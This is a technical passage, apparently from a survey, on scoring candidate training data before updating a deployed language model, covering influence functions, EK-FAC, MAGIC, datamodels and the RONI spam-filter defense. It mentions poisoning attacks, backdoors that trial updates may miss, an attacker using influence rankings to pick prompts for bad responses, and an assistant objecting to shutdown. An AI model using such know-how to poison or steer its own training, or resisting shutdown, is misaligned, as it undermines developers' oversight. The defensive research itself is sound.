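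Computing the gradient still takes about as much work as training on the candidate once. Grosse and colleagues point out that scoring an entire pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. For an update that uses each example once, scoring every candidate would roughly double the computation. This may still cost less than a careful reading. At the speed Kowal and colleagues measured, influence scores cost about a fifteenth of the earlier estimate for a language model judge, excluding the curvature calculation. A gradient on a larger model would cost more.

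A developer watching for several behaviors can reuse each candidate's gradient for all of them, but needs a separate u in memory for each behavior. For a model with 7 billion weights, u takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 16 behaviors would need 224 gigabytes. Grosse and colleagues compressed each matrix in u to rank 32, storing it as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to 262,144, a factor of 64. They found that the compression caused negligible error. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) had less success with compression in *Under the Influence*. In a small test on a GPT-2-type model, their compressed rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings from two other ways of applying the same kind of curvature.

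Another option is to compress the candidates' gradients by multiplying each one by a fixed random matrix, which gives a much shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves dot products. The developer can store this list and later score the candidate for a behavior that nobody was watching for when the candidate arrived, provided the model has not changed much.

Both u and the candidates' gradients depend on the current weights, so they become outdated as the model learns. The dog example that first helped a network with sparrows and later made it worse shows why keeping them too long is risky. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, provide indirect evidence that u may stay useful as the model changes. They used a formula of the same form as u to compute a change to the weights that suppresses unwanted outputs. When they fine-tuned the model further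 and applied the old change again, it often still worked. They didn't test forecasts about new data, so a developer would need to check how long u remains useful. One way is to recompute u after an update and see whether the new version ranks a few hundred candidates in the same order as the old one. Recomputing ∇f requires only the gradients for a fixed set of test prompts, so the developer could refresh it more often than the curvature.

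The choice of n doesn't affect how candidates rank, but it determines the size of the estimated effect. No value is obviously right, because a deployed model has learned in several stages, with trillions of tokens in one and perhaps a few thousand conversations in another. Influence scores are therefore better suited to choosing which candidates to examine than to enforcing a rule such as "reject anything that lowers refusals by 0.1 points".

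### Giving a behavior a gradient

The formula needs a gradient for f, and many behavior measures don't have a useful one. If f is the share of questions a model answers correctly, a tiny change to the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient is zero, and f jumps when an answer does change.

The simplest substitute is the log probability of a chosen response to a chosen prompt. Grosse and colleagues used this to study an assistant's objection to being shut down. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their f was the average log probability per token of suitable responses to 300 such questions.

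A single response contains much besides the behavior of interest. Training on any polite text might make a polite refusal more probable, for instance. Comparing two responses that differ mainly in the behavior removes some of this. For sentence pairs in which one is grammatical and the other isn't, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, defined the margin m as

m = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

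and used the average of this loss over many pairs as f:

loss on a pair = log(1 + e^(−m))

The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + e^m). A pair on which the model has no preference (m = 0) gets a weight of 0.5, while a pair the model already gets right by a wide margin (m = 3) gets about 0.05. The scores therefore depend mostly on the model's weak preferences. A developer could use the same loss with pairs of honest and flattering responses.

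It is also possible to find a gradient for an average judge score, even though the judge reads text that the model samples. Reinforcement learning relies on this identity:

∇(average score) = average of [score × ∇ log P(response)]

The developer samples responses from the model, has the judge score them, multiplies each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and averages the products. This matches the behavior measure more closely than the probability of a prewritten response does. But the estimate is noisy, and it fails for rare behaviors because if every sampled response scores 0, the estimated gradient is also 0, even if training on the candidates would make the behavior common. Prewritten responses avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to produce them.

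Concept Influence uses yet another f, the projection of the model's activations along a trait's direction.

### Leaving out the curvature

A simpler score replaces H⁻¹ with a constant. For a single step of gradient descent on z, this is the natural estimate:

change in f ≈ −learning rate × ∇f · ∇L(z)

In the one-weight model from the first section, f was the answer to the input 2, so ∇f is 2. The gradient on the candidate was −4 and the learning rate was 0.1. The estimate is −0.1 × 2 × (−4) = 0.8, which exactly matches the actual change from 2.0 to 2.8 because f is a linear function of the weight. For a language model, the estimate is accurate only for small steps. Most language models also train with optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient, so the estimate would need the same rescaling.

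TracIn, a method from 2020, sums these products over the training steps that used z, or over a set of saved checkpoints. A screen has only the current checkpoint because later ones don't exist yet, so TracIn reduces to a single dot product between two gradients. This dot product is called gradient similarity, and the only preparation it needs is computing ∇f.

Examples with large gradients tend to get large dot products. If ∇f has length 1, a candidate whose gradient has length 50 and a cosine of 0.1 with ∇f gets a product of 5, while one whose gradient has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 gets only 4. Ranking by the cosine alone reverses their order, but the cosine doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Ranking this way can also favor very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced factual answers with scores of this kind, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb,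 such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Leaving out the curvature can also change which candidate ranks higher. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1, and f rises by 1 for each unit increase in either weight. Candidate A has gradient (−10, 0) and candidate B (0, −1).

| Candidate | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

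The loss on the rest of the data rises quickly when the first weight moves, so further training on that data would undo most of A's effect, while B's effect would last longer. The simple score better predicts what happens right after one step, and the full formula what happens once the model has trained on everything together. A developer should choose between them based on how long each update lasts and how much old data it replays.

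### EK-FAC and its cost

The full curvature matrix is too large to compute. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its matrix would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Older methods avoid storing the matrix by approximating H⁻¹ ∇f through repeated small corrections. They may need thousands of corrections for every behavior, and each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

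Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds a compact approximation of the matrix that every behavior can share. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it works as follows:

1. Treat the layer separately from all the others, which ignores interactions between layers.
2. Run a sample of training data through the model and record how the layer's inputs vary together, in an M × M matrix. Do the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs, in a P × P matrix. For these gradients, the program samples the next token from the model's own predictions.
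3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, which are directions that vary independently of each other. Combining one direction from each matrix gives M × P new directions for the layer's weights.
4. Measure the curvature along each of these directions. This is the eigenvalue correction. Without it, the method is called K-FAC and estimates the curvatures by multiplying values from the two matrices.
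5. To apply H⁻¹, express ∇f in the new directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus a small constant λ, and convert the result back.

The constant λ, called damping, prevents division by numbers close to zero. If the gradient along a direction is 1 and the curvature is 0.001, dividing the gradient by the curvature gives 1,000. Adding λ = 0.1 to the curvature before dividing gives about 10.

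EK-FAC stores M² + P² + MP numbers for a layer with MP weights. This is three times the number of weights when M and P are equal, and 5.25 times for the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. If every layer of a 7-billion-weight model fell between these two ratios, the approximation would take up about 84 to 147 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The work of finding the eigenvectors grows with M³ + P³, so doubling both M and P multiplies the work by eight but the number of weights by only four. The developer does this work once per checkpoint, however many behaviors and candidates there are.

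In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. The previous record for influence functions was 300 million. To save resources, they covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a tiny language model. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and reduced the scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds. The setup took more than an hour either way.

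The eigenvalue correction may not be worth the additional pass over the data that it requires. Sindlinger and colleagues found that it made almost no difference. On average, 56.1% of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest were relevant, compared with 55.9% for K-FAC.

Grosse and colleagues found that a single training text rarely has much influence on a response, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to screen single items. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would make the response about 2.7 times as probable. For the eight responses whose influences they plotted, no text reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. In their model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. Most of the behaviors they examined therefore came from many small contributions. To forecast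 such a behavior, a screen has to add up many scores, and the formula is least reliable for such sums.

### What the formula estimates when training stops early

The derivation assumed that the model had reached a minimum and that there was only one. Large neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep and wide ones. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined that work, starting with models that satisfy the formula's assumptions, and also examined the procedures researchers use to validate the scores.

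Bae and colleagues asked what the formula was estimating if it wasn't the result of retraining. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from training that continues from the current weights.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the current ones.
- If the model hasn't finished training, retraining also improves it in ways that have nothing to do with the example.
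- The formula treats the effect as linear.
- Computing H⁻¹ ∇f approximately adds some error.

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues argued that these are differences between two questions rather than errors. They called the quantity that influence functions do estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For an added example, it describes the weights that minimize

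mismatch with the model's current predictions + (1/n) L(z) + (λ/2) × (distance from the current weights)²

The PBRF describes how the model would change if it learned from z while changing its other answers and its weights as little as possible.

To compare the alternatives, they removed one example at a time from the training data of several image classifiers. The table shows how closely the influence estimates correlated with the resulting changes in test loss, for handwritten digits:

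| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

A system that learns from deployment continues from its current weights, so the poor results for retraining from scratch matter less for screening. The middle column is closer to what a screen has to predict, but its correlations are also weak. They are imprecise as well, because the team removed only 20 examples from each network.

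*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, also presents the PBRF as an answer to the poor performance of the original formula. But validation against the PBRF can be misleading, because a method can approximate the PBRF almost perfectly and still forecast an update poorly. When Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on a language model with 810 million weights, it matched the PBRF about as well as the slower methods did and better than gradient similarity. They did not test how well the PBRF describes real training, and they expected it to miss large reorganizations of what a model has learned.

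### Whether high scores find relevant data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on language models when they knew where a piece of knowledge had come from. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, then trained matching models on the same text minus every sentence with a certain property. The property was sometimes a point of grammar, such as the difference between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and sometimes a fact, such as which country a city belongs to. If only the model trained on the full text got a question right, the removed sentences had presumably taught it the answer, so they should have high influence scores.

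The team scored up to about five million sentences for each property and checked the ten highest-scoring ones for each question. To isolate the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten contained the right construction for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for "himself" and "herself". For facts, the share was at most 35%. A keyword search found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four points of grammar.

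K-FAC was the best method for all four points of grammar. TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, was the best for facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the worst. In a more realistic test with only the right answer available, the scores worked about as well for facts and two of the points of grammar, but worse for the other two. A developer who can write pairs of wanted and unwanted responses should therefore get better scores than one who has only examples of the unwanted behavior.

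Many of the apparent mistakes were related to the question. For "The boy hurt himself", a high-scoring sentence might resemble "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences on the Wikipedia models mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Related sentences like these may well have contributed to the answer, but the experiment can't confirm it because it checked only what the sentences contained and didn't test what would happen without them.

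Dai and colleagues trained five small language models on Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to score the sentences for 15 points of grammar. For each point of grammar, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the construction, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained the model from scratch. For every point of grammar and every model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for a different point of grammar lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the high-scoring sentences were not just generally useful ones.

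This is good evidence that influence scores can find groups of examples that matter, including ones a reader would overlook. Dai and colleagues tested only whether the effect was larger than for random sentences, not whether the scores predicted its size. They also caution against treating a score as a direct forecast of what retraining would do.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting influential examples

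Luo and colleagues got much worse results when they fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They used EK-FAC to find the training examples that should most increase or decrease abstention. One supposedly helpful example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response declining to give one. One supposedly harmful example was a vague but confident answer to an obscure question about music.

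They then selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and fine-tuned each model again, either without these examples or with their weight doubled. Removing the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones should have increased abstention. Neither did so reliably, and some changes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better. Keeping each prompt but replacing its response with one that declined to answer increased abstention, while replacing it with one that encouraged answering reduced abstention. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when the team rewrote random examples. The scores had apparently identified prompts where the response strongly affects abstention, but they had not correctly predicted the effect of the existing responses.

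This result is the most worrying one for a screen, because rejecting a candidate is the same operation as deleting it from the training data. A screen that rejected everything that Luo and colleagues ranked as harmful would not have reliably made these models more likely to abstain. The ranking might still help a developer choose which responses to correct before admitting them. It could also help an attacker with access to the weights choose which prompts to pair with bad responses.

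Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of the data, so the fraction removed does not explain why their results were better. One possible reason is that their models learned grammar from scratch, while Luo and colleagues' models already had some tendency to abstain before fine-tuning. Another is that Dai and colleagues tested the same kind of preference between sentences that they had used as f, whereas Luo and colleagues calculated influence on the probability of prewritten responses and then tested whether the model abstained in its own responses. The result of the earlier experiment on bad career advice falls between these two, since removing the most influential examples lowered the misalignment rate only modestly.

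### Choosing layers and combining their scores

Developers can save memory and computation by using gradients from only some of a model's layers. Earlier research recommended the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors, because the gradients of different examples cancel out less there. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that the amount of cancellation had little or no relation to how well a layer's influence scores worked.

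In one experiment, researchers added mislabeled examples to eight standard language tasks, scored all the training examples using one group of layers at a time, removed the 30% with the worst scores, and trained the model again. For Mistral 7B, the early and middle attention layers worked best, and the best layers beat the worst by 10% to 15% in accuracy. The final classification layer was usually the worst. For the smaller RoBERTa-Large, later attention layers worked best. For Llama 3.2 1B, no combination of method and layers beat removing examples at random. Its mislabeled examples clustered at both ends of the ranking, so many of them were scored as especially helpful.

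Measuring influence in only a few layers can also miss part of the effect. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly across the layers of their language models, and that the middle layers captured more abstract similarities.

How the developer combines the layers' scores also matters. Suppose three layers give a candidate scores of 9, −1 and −1, where a negative score means harm. The average is positive, although two of the three scores indicate harm. Vitel and Chhabra proposed voting instead of averaging. For each test example, each layer gives k votes to the training example it scores lowest, k − 1 votes to the next lowest, and so on. Voting often improved the results, especially for TracIn on Mistral, but made them worse for cosine scores. It only ranks candidates against each other, so it doesn't estimate the size of any candidate's effect.

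Vitel and Chhabra also suggest a way to check the scores without retraining for every combination of layers and method. The developer mixes known bad examples into the data and counts how many are among the 30% with the worst scores. With voting, this count predicted accuracy after retraining well for most methods on RoBERTa and Mistral, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.9. On Llama, where the scores had failed, the correlation was never higher than 0.6.

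## Attribution that follows the whole training run

An influence function uses gradients and curvature from one checkpoint, but an update may take thousands of steps, and each later step changes the effect of an earlier example. For a model with one weight, a later step multiplies that effect by

1 − learning rate × curvature

In the one-weight model from the first section, the learning rate was 0.1 and the curvature was 2, so a step on d multiplied the effect of z by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, reducing it from 0.8 to 0.64. Small differences in this factor compound over many steps. A factor of 0.999 leaves 37% of the effect after 1,000 steps, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by 2.7. Both kinds of factor can occur in a neural network because its curvature is negative in some directions. A formula with only a small error for the next step can therefore be badly wrong by the end of the run.

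### Datamodels

One way around this is to train many models on different data and look for a pattern in the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, such as half of it.
2. Train a model on the subset from scratch and record its output on a chosen test image.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset.

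The fitted formula, or datamodel, is

predicted output = b + sum of θ_j over every example j in the subset

Here b is a constant, and θ_j estimates the effect of including example j, averaged over many random choices of the other data. The fitting procedure pushes most θ values to zero, on the assumption that few training images matter for any one test image.

For subsets not used in the fitting, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 models trained on the same subset. The datamodels also showed that, for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the classifier wrong.

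Fitting the datamodels took 300,000 training runs on random halves of the data, or 1.5 million on random tenths. The classifier was small enough to train on half of the data in 17 seconds, so 300,000 runs would cost about $2,800 at $2 per processor-hour. If each run took an hour, 300,000 runs would take 34 years on one machine. The same runs can be used for any number of test images, but not to estimate the effect of a new candidate, because the formula depends only on which examples are present and has no θ for an example that was never in the pool.

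### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets of the training data, use the method to predict how a model trained on each subset would behave, and then train those models. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over the behaviors tested. A score of 1 means the method always ranks the subsets correctly, and 0 is no better than guessing.

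Suppose a researcher leaves out five groups of examples, one at a time:

| Group left out | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Only B and C are out of order, each by one place. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9, even though every prediction is at least six times too small. A developer who wants to reject candidates above a certain predicted effect therefore cannot rely on a high LDS alone.

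Random variation between training runs lowers the score of even a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use the relation

measured score = noise-free score ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of runs averaged for each subset, and λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of data. The relation holds for ordinary correlation and approximately for rank correlation. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2. With one run per subset, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 on the classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. With five runs, a common choice, it would score 0.77 and 0.96.

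Some of the low scores in earlier research may therefore come from noisy tests. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from as few as two runs per subset and corrected for it. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs. A second correction, for the limited number of subsets, made 32 subsets as informative as 96 on the image task.

### Replaying a run backward

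*MAGIC* predicts how one particular run would have gone with different data. It gives each training example a weight that multiplies its loss, where 1 means normal training and 0 means leaving the example out. The final behavior is a function of these weights, and the method calculates the exact derivative of that behavior with respect to each one. Removing a set of examples should change the behavior by roughly minus the sum of their derivatives.

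The calculation goes backward through the training run. Suppose the one-weight model takes a training step on z and then one on d, and the behavior is its answer to the input 2. The weight goes from 1 to 1.4 and then to 1.32, so the answer is 2.64.

1. Start at the end. Raising the final weight by 1 raises the answer by 2.
2. Go back through the step on d, which moved the weight by −0.08. The derivative for d is 2 × (−0.08) = −0.16.
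3. Carry the sensitivity back past that step: 2 × (1 − 0.1 × 2) = 1.6.
4. Go back through the step on z, which moved the weight by 0.4. The derivative for z is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

| Left out | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| z | 2.64 − 0.64 = 2.00 | 2.00 |
| d | 2.64 + 0.16 = 2.80 | 2.80 |
| z and d | 2.64 − 0.64 + 0.16 = 2.16 | 2.00 |

The last prediction is wrong because d lowered the answer only by undoing part of what z had done. Without z, removing d changes nothing. So predictions for groups can be wrong even when the derivatives are exact.

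Going backward through training requires the model's state at every step. For a model with 7 billion weights, one state takes up about 84 gigabytes, including the running averages that the usual optimizer keeps, so 1,000 states would need 84 terabytes. An algorithm called REPLAY stores only about log T states for a run of T steps and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. This takes about T + T log T training steps in total. In practice, tracing one behavior takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

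The predictions were far more accurate than those of earlier methods. *MAGIC* reports a score of 0.96 on an image classifier when random 1% subsets of the training data were removed, while the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. On the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, its method scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. Its predictions were also the right size, which the LDS does not test. Accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew to 20%.

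The comparison favors MAGIC because the test fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, while the earlier methods are designed to predict the average over many runs. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the weight given to a training example changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps often fixes this, and a deployed model has trained for much longer.

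### Many behaviors at once

Each behavior needs its own replay, so 16 behaviors would take 48 to 80 times as much compute as the update. A behavior measure that averages a differentiable score over 200 prompts still needs only one replay, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. But a developer may want to know which data affected the score on each prompt, and that would take a separate replay for each one.

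*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by running replays on mixtures of prompts. If two training examples have influences of 2 and −1 on one prompt and 1 and 3 on another, a replay on the sum of the prompts gives 3 and 2. The program can estimate the separate influences from a few well-chosen mixtures, each paired with an additional forward pass through the training run.

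The best mixtures depend on the goal. One of the team's two algorithms, MAGE, minimizes the total error, which depends mostly on the prompts with the largest influences. The other, SPELL, gives every prompt equal importance and gets a higher LDS. The table shows SPELL's scores for 500 test inputs after removing 1% of the data:

| Replays | Image classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
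| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Avoiding 80% of the replays therefore lowers the score by almost half. A developer with a short list of behaviors would probably do better to calculate the attribution for each one exactly.

### Long runs, short windows and new seeds

A later test of MAGIC found much narrower limits. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and tested them on a combination of operations left out of the training data. They then used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens, removed random 1% subsets and retrained.

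On a full run of 30,518 steps, the backward sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, doubling about every 150 steps, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the sensitivity kept the numbers finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, values that chance could easily explain.

Short stretches of training worked much better. With the larger model, of 152 million weights, four windows of 100 steps had median scores of 0.86 to 0.99. Results for the model with 86 million weights depended heavily on the training recipe:

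| Steps | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

The team varied batch size and number of steps together, so the experiments don't separate their effects. Setting a small constant in the optimizer to zero made the scores overflow even in a short window, and setting it high enough to stabilize training prevented the model from learning arithmetic. A routine update to a deployed model may resemble a short window more than a full training run, but a developer would have to validate the scores for the update's training recipe.

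Gradient similarity, which a developer can calculate when a candidate arrives, did poorly in the same experiments. It scored between −0.08 and 0.21 on subsets where MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99. Its rankings did not predict the effects of retraining, even though they looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful data and web text among the most harmful.

Even accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When the team scored the same blocks with a different batch size or optimizer, the rank correlations between the results ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the random seed gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. A conversation may therefore score high because it arrived at a sensitive moment in that run, so rejecting it before a run with a new seed may achieve nothing.

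Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and also among the most harmful 5%. When the team deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 126 when they deleted the isolated facts instead, and 148 when they deleted random blocks. So scores from one run are more reliable for judging a kind of data than a single item.

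### Attribution with randomness included

Nguyen and colleagues recommend treating an example's influence as a distribution over training runs. If a candidate example scores 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 in four runs, the average is 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.15, so even the sign of its influence is uncertain.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict how removing a training example would change the whole distribution of trained models. They train several models, follow the example's effect through each run, and shift each model by the predicted amount. The shifted models approximate what retraining without the example would produce. In a test on handwritten digits, retraining confirmed the predicted changes in the spread of the models' outputs. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the result of this step-by-step calculation approaches that of the classical influence formula as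 training becomes very long, which may explain why the formula sometimes works for neural networks.

Another approach considers many possible models near the current one. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take noisy training steps while pulling the weights back toward the checkpoint, which gives a sample of nearby models. They then calculate

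influence of z on f = −covariance of (loss on z) and f

Suppose f is the rate of flattery. If the nearby models with a lower loss on z also flatter more, the covariance is negative and the influence is positive. Training on z lowers the loss on z, so it should also increase flattery.

The formula needs no curvature matrix. It uses only the values of f, so in principle f could be a judge's score. A developer could score a new candidate by running it through saved copies of the nearby models. With 500 copies, that takes 500 passes per candidate, which is far more compute than one gradient takes. Kreer and colleagues find the method more efficient than EK-FAC for small numbers of test inputs or for scoring individual tokens, and less efficient when many inputs can share EK-FAC's setup computation. The method often predicted the results of retraining at least as well as EK-FAC did.

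The method is still local because it samples around one checkpoint and doesn't follow the update. Sampling can also be biased, and no one has a reliable rule for how far from the checkpoint to sample. In slides for a 2026 talk on the method, Kreer and colleagues put its current limits at models of about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens of data.

### Opposite effects early and late

A training example's influence can also change from helpful to harmful in language models, as it did when the dog example first helped a network with sparrows and later hurt it. Lee and colleagues, who ran that experiment, used Bayesian influence to study Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Early on, training on opening brackets and similar marks helped the models predict closing ones, and vice versa. As the models learned to tell the two apart, training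 on either kind soon began to hurt prediction of the other.

Their theory also predicts that some data matters most when a model is about to switch from one way of solving a problem to another. If the model is in the new state with probability p, one part of the data's influence is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the two states are equally likely and about 0.01 when p is 1%. The theory describes an idealized learner, but experiments gave it some support. Removing an example for a short time did the most damage at the stage where its estimated influence peaked.

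A score for the whole run can hide changes in an example's influence during training. If an example raises a behavior by 3 points early in training and lowers it by 3 points later, its total influence is zero. That may be the right score for the final model, but a system that releases new checkpoints during training would expose users to the early increase.

### Scoring candidates with a trial run

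A developer can follow each candidate's effect for a limited number of training steps, which is a compromise between using a single gradient and replaying the full run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) score candidates by their predicted effect K steps later. With K = 0, the score needs only the current state of training. A larger K accounts for more of how later training changes the effect, but approximation errors build up with every step, and they build up faster at a high learning rate. In a test on handwritten digits, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. Selecting data this way during training generally worked at least as well as scoring it over a complete run and then retraining.

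The formula also has to match the optimizer. Many earlier methods assumed plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient. For GPT-2 at a low learning rate, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Deng and colleagues selected data to reduce the model's loss, so their results don't show how well the method would screen for dishonesty or flattery.

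Replaying a full run requires a run that already contains the candidates, so the developer can't use it to screen a single conversation on arrival. The developer has to collect a batch, train a copy of the model on it, replay that run for each behavior, and then train again without the rejected items. With one behavior, this takes roughly four to six times as much computation as the update alone. The developer can also test the trained copy directly, so the main benefit of the replay is to identify which items caused a change.

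For example, suppose a trial update lowers refusals by 1 point, and the scores of 20 conversations account for 0.8 points of the drop. The developer can then predict the effect of rejecting those conversations, or any other group, without another replay. The second training run tests that prediction. It should use the same seed, data order and settings as the trial run, with the rejected items' weights set to zero, because the scores apply only to the trial run. The scores also leave out the changes in later user data that Rege describes.

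## Trying the update before admitting it

The most direct way to find out what a candidate does is to train one copy of the model with it and another without it, then compare the two. This measures the behavioral effect instead of estimating it from gradients or activations. But every comparison takes two training runs and enough test responses to distinguish a real difference from chance.

### Reject On Negative Impact

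Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used this method to protect SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labeled emails. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

raw word score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

In a dictionary attack on a spam filter, someone sends spam that contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these emails are spam, but it also learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When such emails made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

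The defense, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from mail already collected.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the candidate if it clearly increases the number of errors.

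Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 105 dictionary-attack emails and 120 ordinary spam emails. It rejected every attack email and none of the ordinary spam. Each attack email caused the filter to misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate test emails, while each ordinary spam email caused an average of at most 4.4 more.

RONI works partly because its training sets are so small. Suppose a word appears in 2 of 10 legitimate emails and in none of 10 spam emails, so its raw spam score is 0. Adding one dictionary-attack email raises the score to 0.31. With 2,500 emails of each kind and the same proportions, the score would rise to only 0.002. A developer could exaggerate a conversation's effect on a language model in the same way, by training a copy of the model on that conversation and very little else. But the result might not match the real update. For example, Clarke and colleagues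 found that one kind of poison worked only alongside plenty of clean data.

RONI failed against focused attacks, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The attack emails contain words that the attacker expects in the bid. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted emails. RONI could not distinguish these attack emails from ordinary spam because the email they would harm had not yet arrived. Similarly, a trial of a language model can miss a backdoor if no test prompt contains the trigger.

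### Trial updates, staged release and rollback

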